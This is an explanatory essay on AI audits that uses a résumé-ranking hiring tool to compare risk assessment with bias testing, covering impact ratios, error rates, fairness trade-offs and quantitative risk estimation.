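# Combining Risk Assessment and Technical Testing in AI Audits

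## What AI audits, risk assessments and technical tests are

An AI audit is an independent evaluation of an AI system against stated criteria, carried out for people outside the organisation that builds or uses the system. It can include both risk assessment and technical testing. A risk assessment is a structured judgement of who the system's use could harm, how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. A technical test measures how the system behaves on defined data. The most common technical test in audits is the bias test, which compares how the system treats different groups of people. People who design audits disagree about whether risk assessment or technical testing should come first, and how much each should determine the other.

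The example throughout is a hiring tool. An employer receives several hundred applications for one post and buys software to sort them. The software scores each résumé for fit with the job and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter interviews from the top of the list. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination, warns that such tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

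### Audits and second-party assessments

The word "audit" covers such different activities that the bare claim that somebody has audited an AI system is hard to check. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern financial audit from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited accounts to investors, who wanted a check on the managers of large firms. Social scientists use the same word for a field experiment. In one that Mökander recounts, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were similar except that some had white-sounding names and others had black-sounding ones. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. The experiment was in effect a bias test of human recruiters, run without asking the employers for permission.

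Hasan, Brown and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, take the stricter sense of "audit" from finance. Such an audit involves three parties: the auditor, the organisation being examined, and the public, users or other outsiders on whose behalf the auditor works. The auditor applies transparent rules or laws to decide whether the system complies. A second-party assessment involves only the organisation and the outside advisers it hires. It is a service to the client and usually ends in recommendations.

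The vendor of the ranking tool might commission either. If it hires consultants to look for weaknesses before a launch, they can work with the developers, look into any harm that seems to matter and propose changes. The vendor then relies on what they find. When a law forbids employers to use the tool without a recent audit, as New York City's does, the employer or the vendor still has to arrange the audit, but applicants and regulators need to be able to trust it.

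So who pays for the work does not determine which kind of work it is. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, count an auditor as independent if the auditor has no contract with the organisation, or if the organisation pays the fee under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Paid audits are the norm in finance. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bars anyone who has helped to develop, distribute or use a hiring tool from auditing it. It also bars anyone who has an employment relationship with, or a material financial interest in, the vendor or an employer that wants to use the tool.

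Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that, because the assessors work closely with the client, even a published second-party report gives outsiders less assurance of objectivity than an audit would. People who worked for BABL AI, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, wrote both their paper and the one by Lam and colleagues. They know the practice first-hand and have a commercial interest in demand for it. Confidentiality agreements kept Hasan and colleagues from describing real clients, so they use illustrative cases instead.

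Either kind of engagement can include a risk assessment, technical tests or both. Mökander separates technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine whether the provider manages quality adequately. The auditor does not have to run the tests. In the arrangement Lam and colleagues develop, the vendor tests its own tool and the auditor checks the evidence. They argue that this is efficient and that auditors may not be able to judge their own testing impartially, though they grant that testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping.

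### What a risk assessment produces

A risk assessment produces a ranked list of possible harms. For the ranking tool, these might include rejecting qualified applicants, leaking personal data from résumés, and leading recruiters to trust its ranking more than they should.

Two estimates fix the ranking. Severity is how bad a harm would be, and likelihood is how probable or frequent it is. Multiplied together, they give the expected harm:

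expected harm = severity × likelihood

In an invented example, assessors rate severity from 1 to 5, giving a data leak a 4 and the wrongful rejection of a qualified applicant a 3. They expect a leak to affect 1 in 1,000 applicants and wrongful rejection to affect 50. Multiplying severity by the number affected gives expected harms of 4 for the leak and 150 for wrongful rejection, so wrongful rejection ranks first. Hasan and colleagues also estimate the harms of whatever the organisation would do without the system, which here means recruiters reading every résumé. This comparison matters because recruiters also reject qualified people, and a harm that is just as common without the system is a weaker reason to object to it.

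The product looks more exact than it is. A severity score of 4 is a judgement, and the harm it describes is not necessarily a third worse than one scored 3. Still, the list compares different kinds of harm and gives an order for dealing with them, which no single measurement can do. Lam and colleagues distinguish audits from risk assessments partly because an audit must reach a determination that outsiders can act on, such as pass or fail, while the output of a risk assessment is open-ended.

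### What a bias test produces

A bias test ends in a number or an observed failure. The simplest measure starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool passes on to the next stage. Say that 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass. The selection rates are 60% and 45%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

impact ratio for women = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

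Some ranking tools give every applicant a score but have no pass mark. For these tools, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. It then calculates the ratio in the same way.

The result is usually judged by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US guidelines. According to EEOC (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. If three more women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, and the agencies would generally not have regarded it as evidence of adverse impact.

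The same text warns against applying the threshold mechanically. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. If 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women pass, the ratio is again 0.75, but a gap of three people would often arise by chance. A ratio above 0.8 can count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. If 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,400 of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.9, but a gap of 600 people is very unlikely to arise by chance.

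The four-fifths rule's official standing in the United States is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department said that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (unequal effects without proof of intent) violate the Constitution. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), also calls the agency's regulations on validation studies unlawful. Employers use these studies to show that a selection method relates to the job. The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) projects an effective date of January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Burrows regards the administration's campaign as an attack on a foundational civil rights protection.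 The withdrawal would not change the statute, as the National Law Review points out, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring claims over unequal effects. Anyone could also still calculate impact ratios if the four-fifths threshold were withdrawn.

A deeper limit of the impact ratio, whatever the threshold, is that it ignores who was qualified. Error rates take this into account. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool rejected, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it passed. The table shows two imaginary tools that each pass 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women.

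| | Qualified applicants | Qualified and passed | Unqualified and passed | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, men | 50 | 45 | 15 | 10% | 30% |
| Tool A, women | 50 | 35 | 10 | 30% | 20% |
| Tool B, men | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Tool B, women | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Both tools have an impact ratio of 0.75, but Tool A turns away qualified women three times as often as qualified men, while Tool B makes no mistakes, at least if the label "qualified" is sound. To calculate an error rate, a tester needs an independent and unbiased way to decide which applicants deserved to pass, and Hasan and colleagues note that this is not trivial. If the labels come from a biased recruiter's past decisions, Tool B's lack of errors only shows that it reproduced those decisions.

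Error rates also don't measure the severity of mistakes. A false negative rate of 30% means that the system rejects 30% of the qualified applicants. Further testing on résumés can't show how much each rejection harms the applicant, whether the applicant had other openings, or whether a false positive would be worse, as it might be in the hiring of surgeons.

### Why the order of work is in dispute

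"One cannot test for everything," Hasan and colleagues write. For instance, one worked example in the New York City rule is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". When the applicants are split by sex, the lower impact ratio is 0.82, just above four-fifths. When they are split into 14 groups by sex and race or ethnicity together, the lowest is 0.33, for Asian women, of whom there are 12. Splitting those groups further by three age bands and by disability (yes or no) would make 84 groups, with an average of two applicants each. The ratios stop meaning much well before the groups get that small. Testers also have to choose among measures, as the two imaginary tools show, and among sources of data. Small vendors in particular often have no access to real résumés with reliable labels for race and sex. Somebody has to decide what to leave out before there are any test results to base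 the decision on.

Risk assessors, by contrast, can consider any harm they think of, but may have little evidence of how likely it is beyond research on similar products, press reports and interviews. The figure of 50 wrongful rejections per thousand applicants was a guess of this kind. If a test of the ranking tool showed that the true figure was 1, the expected harm would drop from 150 to 3, below the data leak's 4. An assessor who ranks harms without measuring what can be measured can therefore direct an organisation's money and attention to the wrong problem, and lead a tester who relies on that ranking to test for the wrong harms.

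There are three main views of what to do about this. Hasan and colleagues think the risk assessment should come first and determine which tests are run. A second view is that a law or standard should prescribe the test, with the same measure and the same groups for every system, as New York City does for hiring tools. The third is that testers should search widely for failures before anyone ranks the risks.

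## The case for letting the risk assessment choose the tests

Hasan and colleagues think a risk assessment should guide the choice of groups, data and measures for a bias test. Their stronger reasons are factual. For example, a tester who doesn't know how recruiters use a ranking tool may measure something that makes little difference to applicants. Their other reasons concern values, because measures of fairness conflict and choosing one means deciding which harms matter most.

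### From the target to the tests

The assessors and the client first agree on which algorithms and datasets to examine, how much of the client's own testing to use, and which results, if any, to publish. They also pick provisional measures, based on the client's needs and a best guess at the likely harms. The risk assessment then corrects these measures.

Next the assessors list everyone whose rights or interests the system could affect, and every way it could harm them. They read research on similar technology and press reports of complaints, then talk to customers, designers, developers and support staff. They don't yet judge how serious or likely each harm is. Hasan and colleagues separate listing from ranking so that nobody drops a harm before looking at it properly. For a hiring tool, applicants usually come first, because the risks to the vendor and the employer mostly follow from harm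 to applicants, but the assessors shouldn't assume this.

The list of people at risk and the list of harms each help auditors fill in the other. If a driverless car is bad at recognising small bodies, or loses track of them when they pass behind parked vehicles, children and cyclists belong on the first list. Conversely, finding out who applies for a job can show which biases to test for in a hiring system.

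Next, the assessors rank the harms. They group them by the product feature that causes them and ask how much the product needs that feature. If reading the "hobbies" section of a résumé doesn't improve a ranking tool's results, the vendor can remove that input. For each remaining harm, the assessors multiply severity by likelihood, and they do the same for the closest alternative without AI.

A system can cause significant harm even if it reduces the total amount of harm. In an example from Hasan and colleagues, driverless cars might hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. The assessors would still count the harm as significant if people of colour made up a larger share of the victims than they do with human drivers.

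For hiring, there is decent evidence about the alternative. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the rate of contact from employers by 2.1 percentage points. An assessor could compare a tool's racial gap with that figure, but only roughly, because being contacted by an employer is not the same as passing a screening tool.

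Finally, the assessors go back to the draft measures. They may recommend new tests for risks they have uncovered, and the client has to agree to any additions. After that the scope stays fixed, and the assessors run the tests or check the client's own. The results can change the ranking of the harms.

Hasan and colleagues base this account on four years of consulting, but confidentiality limited them to invented examples. They can't cite a real system in which the risk assessment led to a test that caught something a standard test had missed. Their firm also sells such assessments. The case for their view therefore has to rest on its reasoning and on other people's experiments.

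### Choosing groups and outputs for a hiring tool

Their main example is software that extracts information from résumés and feeds it into a ranking algorithm. An assessor who knows what qualifications the job requires can ask whether the features the algorithm relies on are good signs of those qualifications and whether they are fair to use. School names, hobbies and interests might be proxies for race, gender or class. Hasan and colleagues would therefore compare how the algorithm ranks different groups overall, and how it ranks applicants from different groups who are equally qualified or whose applications are otherwise identical.

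The worry about proxies is well founded. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) on résumés without names. They wrote 100 résumés for real job descriptions in Singapore and made 40 variants of each, changing only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. The models could identify the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages, and they inferred gender from the other details. Generally, résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men did best, and those with markers of Malay and Indian women did worst.

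Removing the names would not have made the tool blind to ethnicity. Testing with the usual American categories would also have been a mistake, because they put Chinese, Malay and Indian applicants together as "Asian", and the relevant groups depend on where the employer is hiring.

The results also depended on the hiring procedure. Tan and colleagues asked the models to choose between a variant and the original résumé, and separately to score every résumé from 1 to 100. In the scoring task, male résumés ranked above female ones in all four ethnic groups. In the head-to-head task, this held for Chinese and Caucasian applicants, but Indian and Malay women ranked above the men of their groups. An employer who shortlists the top scorers needs the scoring test. If only the highest score gets an applicant shortlisted, losing a single point can exclude them. All the variants for a job had the same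 qualifications and should have tied for first place, but on average a given group had a résumé with the top score in only about 30% of jobs.

Keita and colleagues found that the result of a bias test also depends on which output is tested. They gave five LLMs 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that differed in gender and ethnic cues, and asked for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short written recommendation. When told to consider the entire profile, all five models gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by about 1% to 3%, whether they were playing a regular recruiter or a senior HR expert. The job lists leaned only slightly towards management for men. The recommendations described the female versions with more words for warmth and fewer for agency, though this largely echoed adjectives that the researchers had put into the résumés. An auditor who tested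 only the job lists would have found much less bias than one who tested the salary estimates, so a clean result on job lists gives little assurance about a tool that an employer uses to set pay offers.

Several of these models were old by late 2026, and the cues were deliberately stereotyped, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in the products employers now buy. The finding that the gaps depended on setting and output is harder to dismiss, because it appeared when the same models read the same résumés.

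### How page order changes the measure

Lam and colleagues describe a case in which a fact about the user interface changes what a tester should measure. A risk assessment finds that a hiring tool displays candidates in pages, and that recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. The reviewer of the risk assessment should tell the reviewer of the bias test, who then has to check whether the bias measure takes this into account.

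They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. The tool ranks 100 applicants from each of two groups and shows 20 per page.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 52 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 0.92 |
| Appeared on the first page | 14 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 0.43 |

New York City's scoring rate, which counts the applicants above the median, gives a ratio of 0.92, well above four-fifths. But the median falls between the 100th and 101st applicants, on the boundary between pages five and six. If recruiters mostly read page one, an applicant ranked 90th is not much better off than one ranked 110th, and the ratio that matters is 0.43, although both ratios are correct for the same ranking.

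One first page is weak evidence, however. If the tool ranked people at random, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would still occur about one time in ten. A tester would need to combine the first pages for many job openings before drawing a conclusion.

There is good reason to think that recruiters behave this way. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) distinguishes a screener who reads every application and picks the best few from one who stops after finding enough acceptable candidates. The second kind may never reach a strong applicant far down the list. In an experiment reported in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, people who used an AI ranking paid more attention to the applicants near the top. A ranking can also exaggerate differences between applicants. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a matching tool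 that shows recruiters an ordered list without scores, so they can't see when two candidates are nearly equal. The recruiters saw it mainly as a search tool, while its developers saw it as a ranking tool. An assessor can discover this difference by interviewing both groups, but not by testing the software for bias.

*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025) found too few people from minority groups in the early ranks for many searches on LinkedIn's recruiting platform. Some groups' positions also varied more from day to day. A test that takes one snapshot would miss this variation, which matters because a candidate who stays near the top for several days has more chances to be picked.

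Measures for ranked lists already exist. One is skew, which *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) suggests for recruiters' search engines. It compares a group's share of the list with its desired share, based on the pool of available candidates. In the invented example, Group 2 makes up 50% of the pool and 30% of the first page. But to calculate skew, a tester has to decide how many of the top-ranked candidates to count. The right cut-off might be 10, 20 or 50, depending on the product and its users.

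### What the test data must be like

Hasan and colleagues set three requirements for test data:

- The data should imitate, as far as possible, the conditions in which people use the system.
- They should include race, gender and other protected attributes as reported by the people themselves, so that testers can also form combined groups such as Black women.
- They should contain enough cases in the areas of ethical concern to give statistically significant results.

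*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows why realistic conditions matter. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove most bias from LLMs that screened résumés. Karvonen and Marks kept such instructions but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models that had looked unbiased now produced interview rates that differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups.

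The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. An assessor who relied on the history of human hiring would have expected the opposite. The assessor would still have chosen the right groups to compare, though, and an ordinary comparison would have detected a gap in either direction. It is therefore safer to use a risk assessment to choose the groups than to decide in advance which group is disadvantaged.

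The second requirement is that the labels are accurate. People are usually the best judges of their own race and gender, although collecting this information creates privacy risks. With invented résumés there is nobody to ask, so the label is only what the tester meant to convey. Keita and colleagues checked whether four models could recognise the groups their résumés were meant to represent. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. When they didn't identify the group, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell. A null result for Native American applicants in such a test might mean that the model treats them fairly, or that it didn't recognise them as Native American.

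The third requirement can be hard to meet because even a large dataset may contain very few people from the group at risk. For example, the risk assessment of the ranking tool might identify qualified women returning from a career break as a group at risk, but a set of 1,000 résumés might include only 20 of them. If the tool rejects 6 of the 20, the observed rejection rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. If the set included 500 of these women and the tool rejected 150, the interval would run from about 26% to 34%. To collect data on enough of them, the tester has to know about the concern beforehand.

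In practice, the requirements conflict. Real résumés often lack reliable labels and include few people from small groups. Testers can invent as many résumés as they like for any group, but these may differ from real ones in subtle ways. For vendors without good data, Hasan and colleagues recommend using the risk assessment to narrow down the possible failures, then creating synthetic data to target them. This is sensible, but it makes the test depend heavily on the assessment, because an invented dataset is unlikely to expose a problem that nobody thought of when writing it. It also doesn't show how common a problem is. Tan and colleagues say that their gaps measure the models' vulnerability to conspicuous cues and are not estimates of real-world discrimination.

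### Why measures of fairness conflict

Even with perfect data, the tester has to choose a measure, and no system can do well on all of them. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 in Group 1 and 30 in Group 2 are qualified. A screen that makes no errors selects 50% of Group 1 and 30% of Group 2, so its impact ratio is 0.6, well below the four-fifths threshold.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that requiring equal selection rates can rule out even a perfect predictor. It can also permit an obviously unfair one that selects qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at equal rates. The paper proposes two alternatives. "Equalized odds" requires both groups to have the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate. The weaker "equal opportunity" requires only the false negative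 rates to match, so that qualified people have the same chance of being selected in either group.

The table shows four possible screens for the same 200 applicants. In each cell with two figures, the first is for Group 1 and the second for Group 2.

| Screen | Number passed | Impact ratio | False negative rate | False positive rate | Share of those passed who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
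| No errors | 50 / 30 | 0.60 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Equal selection rates | 40 / 40 | 1.00 | 20% / 0% | 0% / 14% | 100% / 75% |
| Equal error rates | 50 / 38 | 0.76 | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 63% |
| A pass means the same in both groups | 50 / 30 | 0.60 | 20% / 20% | 20% / 9% | 80% / 80% |

Only the screen with equal selection rates satisfies the four-fifths rule, and it does so by rejecting 10 qualified people from Group 1 and passing 10 unqualified people from Group 2. The screen with equal error rates gives qualified people in both groups the same chance of passing, but a recruiter should be less confident that someone who passed is qualified if that person is from Group 2 rather than Group 1. The last screen removes that difference but has unequal false positive rates.

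The trade-off in the last two rows is unavoidable. Chouldechova (2017) derives it in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* from an equation that links four quantities:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the share of the group that is truly positive, meaning qualified, and PPV is the share of those passed who are qualified. For the last screen, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups. The equation then gives a false positive rate of 20% for the group with p = 0.5 and about 9% for the group with p = 0.3. As long as p differs between the groups and the screen makes errors, a tester can't keep PPV and both error rates equal across them.

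*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about three conditions on scores. First, about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 should be truly positive in each group, and likewise for other scores. Second, truly positive people should have the same average score in each group. Third, truly negative people should also have the same average score in each group. A scoring system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of positives. Meeting the conditions even approximately requires at least one of these two exceptions to hold approximately.

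The error-free screen is one of those exceptions. It meets all three conditions and still has an impact ratio of 0.6, so the conflict between equal selection rates and accuracy is a separate problem from the one in the theorem. The theorem also applies to human decision-makers, so an employer who goes back to having recruiters read every résumé faces the same trade-offs, probably without measuring them.

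Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica objected that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Others replied that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both statements were true. In the data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. At those rates, any tool with the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

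People who agree on what to compare can still disagree about how to express the comparison. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the choice between a ratio and a difference can matter. If a tool passes 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio is 0.5 but the gap is only one percentage point. If it passes 90% and 72%, the ratio is an acceptable 0.8 but the gap is 18 points.

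The impact ratio is still useful. A ratio of 0.6 is a reason to ask how the employer decided who was qualified, and the criteria might turn out to be biased.

### How the harm bears on the choice

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) argue in *Measuring the right thing* that reporting every measure and letting readers decide only postpones the problem. Someone still has to judge whether the results are acceptable and, when the measures conflict, decide which matters most.

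They base the answer on how the errors harm the people affected. In lending, a false positive is a loan that the borrower can't repay, and default can leave someone much worse off than a refusal would have. They cite simulations in which equalising approval rates between groups gave many people in the disadvantaged group loans they couldn't afford, which harmed the group the policy was meant to help. False positive rates are therefore the ones to watch in lending. In medical diagnosis, false negatives may matter more, because they can leave sick people without treatment.

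Hasan and colleagues reason about hiring in the same way. A false negative keeps a qualified person out of a job, so a higher false negative rate for people of colour would be particularly concerning. For engineers or doctors, false positives are serious too, because an incompetent hire can hurt the public. The choice of test therefore depends partly on the severity of each error, which no bias test can measure.

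The method narrows the choice of tests but doesn't always leave just one. For hiring, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp start from equality of opportunity rather than the costliest error. They take it to mean that a person's background should have no causal influence on the chance of getting the job. That calls for tests that change the background and hold everything else fixed, as in the experiments with paired résumés. The results can conflict with a comparison of false negative rates. A tool that marks down every career break would treat two otherwise identical résumés the same, whatever the name at the top, but could still reject qualified women more often than qualified men. Hasan and colleagues recommend both kinds of comparison, but using both doesn't settle which problem the vendor should fix first when the results conflict.

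### Who should make the value judgements

Hasan and colleagues conclude that because tests embed value judgements, an assessment of the particular system must guide them. The premise is sound, since statistics can't determine which of the four screens in the table is best. But it implies only that someone has to weigh the harms, not that the auditor has to do it or that it has to be done again for every system. A city council could decide once that rejecting qualified applicants is the most important harm from hiring tools, and require every vendor to report false negative rates. The council would also be making a value judgement, and its members would answer to voters.

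Some options fall in between. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* refers to published decision diagrams and rules of thumb for choosing a measure. If a good diagram existed for hiring, the assessor would only have to answer its questions correctly. Lam and colleagues have the company choose and justify certain details, such as whether "selected" means interviewed or hired, and the auditor checks the justification against public criteria.

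The people affected could also have a say. *I think this is fair* (2025) asked participants to choose fairness measures for the personal features they considered important. Of the 26 who focused on fair outcomes, only six used the same measure for every feature. This counts against using a single measure for every feature, but it doesn't support leaving the choice to auditors, whose preferences might differ from those of the people they are supposed to protect.

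When paid assessors choose the measures, the client can influence the choice. In the process that Hasan and colleagues describe, the client's needs partly determine the first choice of measures, and the client has to agree to any new tests. A vendor whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 and equal false negative rates has a reason to prefer the second measure. That measure may be the right one, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the assessors chose it for that reason. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp compare the general problem to greenwashing, in which companies publish the environmental figures that make them look good. They also criticise assessment methods that rely on panels of experts without explaining what the experts should base their choices on. They propose writing down the reasoning in two steps, which would at least give outsiders something to dispute. The first step goes from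 the purpose of fairness in a given setting to a specific idea of fairness, and the second goes from that idea to a measure.

This objection is much weaker against the factual reasons for starting with a risk assessment. A legislature can decide which errors matter most, but it can't know that one product shows 20 candidates on a page, that its users rarely click through to the second, or that a hobby signals ethnicity in one country and nothing in another. It could write a more flexible rule, such as requiring vendors to measure selection at the point where applicants drop out of consideration. But someone would still have to find that point for each product by talking to recruiters and watching them work.

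That kind of fact-finding doesn't depend on the ranked list. If recruiters read only the first page of results, the tester should measure that page, whether wrongful rejection ranks first or fifth among the harms. The ranking matters when ten tests are worth running but the budget covers only three, and its usefulness then depends on how well the assessors rated severity and likelihood.

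## How test results should change the risk assessment

The results of a bias test can overturn the ranking of harms that prompted the test. Hasan and colleagues write that the ranking "can only be completed in light of the bias assessment", because inaccuracy and bias are main sources of harm. They also compare the test results with users' complaints. If people fear a bias that the tests don't find, the remedy may be a clearer explanation of the tool rather than a new algorithm.

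However, they don't say how far a bad result should raise the assessed risk, how far a good one should lower it, or what to do with an imprecise one. Two assessors could follow their process with the same test results and rank the risks differently.

### Rules that turn failures into ratings

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) provides part of a rule for updating a risk assessment after testing. It describes a framework for a company's own employees to review a product before launch. The paper calls this an internal audit, although it lacks the independence of an audit for outsiders. The reviewers begin with a social impact assessment, which covers the harms the product could cause and how severe they could be, and they interview the people who build it. They then start a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering that lists the ways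 a product could fail and ranks them. They use the ranking to decide what to test. After testing, they update the analysis and rate each risk as high, medium or low. They base the risk's likelihood on the failures they saw in testing and its severity on the earlier social research.

One of their hypothetical examples is photo booth software that takes a picture when the customer smiles. At first, the worst outcome seems to be a dissatisfied customer. Testing then shows that the software works less well for some under-represented groups, so a project whose risks seemed trivial now has a fairness problem. The company might retrain the model on more varied faces, or leave the smile trigger off by default.

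The weak point in Raji and colleagues' approach is that it estimates likelihood from adversarial tests, in which testers choose inputs they hope will make the system fail. These tests can show that a failure is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it will happen. Suppose testers write 50 résumés with unusual layouts and the ranking tool misreads 20 of them. The failure rate in the test is 40%, but if only 1% of applicants use such layouts, the tool misreads about 0.4% of all résumés for this reason. Raji and colleagues also don't specify how close the results for different groups must be, though they suggest that the field could develop thresholds for tolerable risk, as safety engineers have.

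A much stricter rule comes from computer security. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) rate how feasible each known type of attack on an AI system is. An assessor inspects specified files, such as configuration files and vulnerability scans, and scores each of the system's defences from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Fixed rules then convert the scores into a rating. If any core defence against an attack scores 0, the attack gets the highest feasibility rating, 3. It gets a 0 only if every core defence scores 3 and every supporting defence scores at least 2. A defence counts as absent if the assessor can't find evidence of it. The system's owner rates the impact of each attack separately.

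A feasibility rating of 3 means that an attacker could carry out the attack, not that anyone often will. Huang and colleagues say that these ratings are not probabilities. They tried the rules on five open-source projects and then raised the scores of up to eight defences in each. The overall ratings improved in all five, but every project still had at least one attack with a feasibility of 3 because another core defence was missing.

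Fixed rules make the last step repeatable, but people still have to score the evidence. When a second assessor independently scored 15 defences in two of the projects, the two assessors agreed exactly on 60% of the scores and were within one level on all but one. The exception was a project's vulnerability scanning, which one assessor scored 0 and the other scored 2.

A vendor could write similar rules for bias tests. For instance, it could rate the risk to a group as high whenever the tool's false negative rate for that group might plausibly exceed the recruiters' own. Everyone would then settle the rule before seeing the results, which is an advantage. But as with all such scales, two risks with the same rating may differ tenfold, and the rating doesn't help anyone choose between them.

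### From test scores to probabilities of harm

Probabilities allow finer comparisons, but a bias test supplies only one of those that an assessor needs. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, splits the expected loss from a failure into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

In hiring, a failure occurs when the tool rejects a qualified applicant. It causes no harm if a recruiter notices and corrects it. A bias test measures the first factor. To measure the second, a tester could mix wrongly rejected résumés into the pile that recruiters review and count how many the recruiters catch. Measuring the third requires research on how rejection affects people. The formula doesn't cover every risk because, as Srivastava notes, harm can happen without any failure, through misuse or even when a system works as intended. Srivastava also says that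 none of the proposed framework has been empirically validated yet.

When nobody can measure a factor directly, researchers can ask experts to estimate it from test scores. The most detailed attempts concern hacking. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. They then showed the experts five exercises of increasing difficulty and asked, for each one, how likely the group would be to succeed with an AI model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder.

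The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% for the models of the time, which are now long out of date, and at 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the whole set. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers dropped two of the seven because they had misunderstood what was asked.

The experts worked in two groups, and discussion moved the groups' estimates apart. For the fourth exercise, the three remaining members of one group settled on 55% to 60%, while the two in the other group both said 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that tidy exercises reveal little about the messy work of building real malware. The groups agreed on what the model could do but not on what that meant outside the test, a problem Murray and colleagues call the inference gap. They argue that more exercises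 of the same kind wouldn't close the gap, but that tests closer to real use might, such as experiments that compare how people perform a task with and without AI.

The same research group then extended the method to a whole chain of events. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. They first estimate each quantity without AI. Experts then estimate it for several levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. A computer draws thousands of random values from these ranges and multiplies them, which produces a spread of possible damage rather than a single figure. To check that reviewers read the estimates critically, the researchers secretly falsified 3 of the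 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

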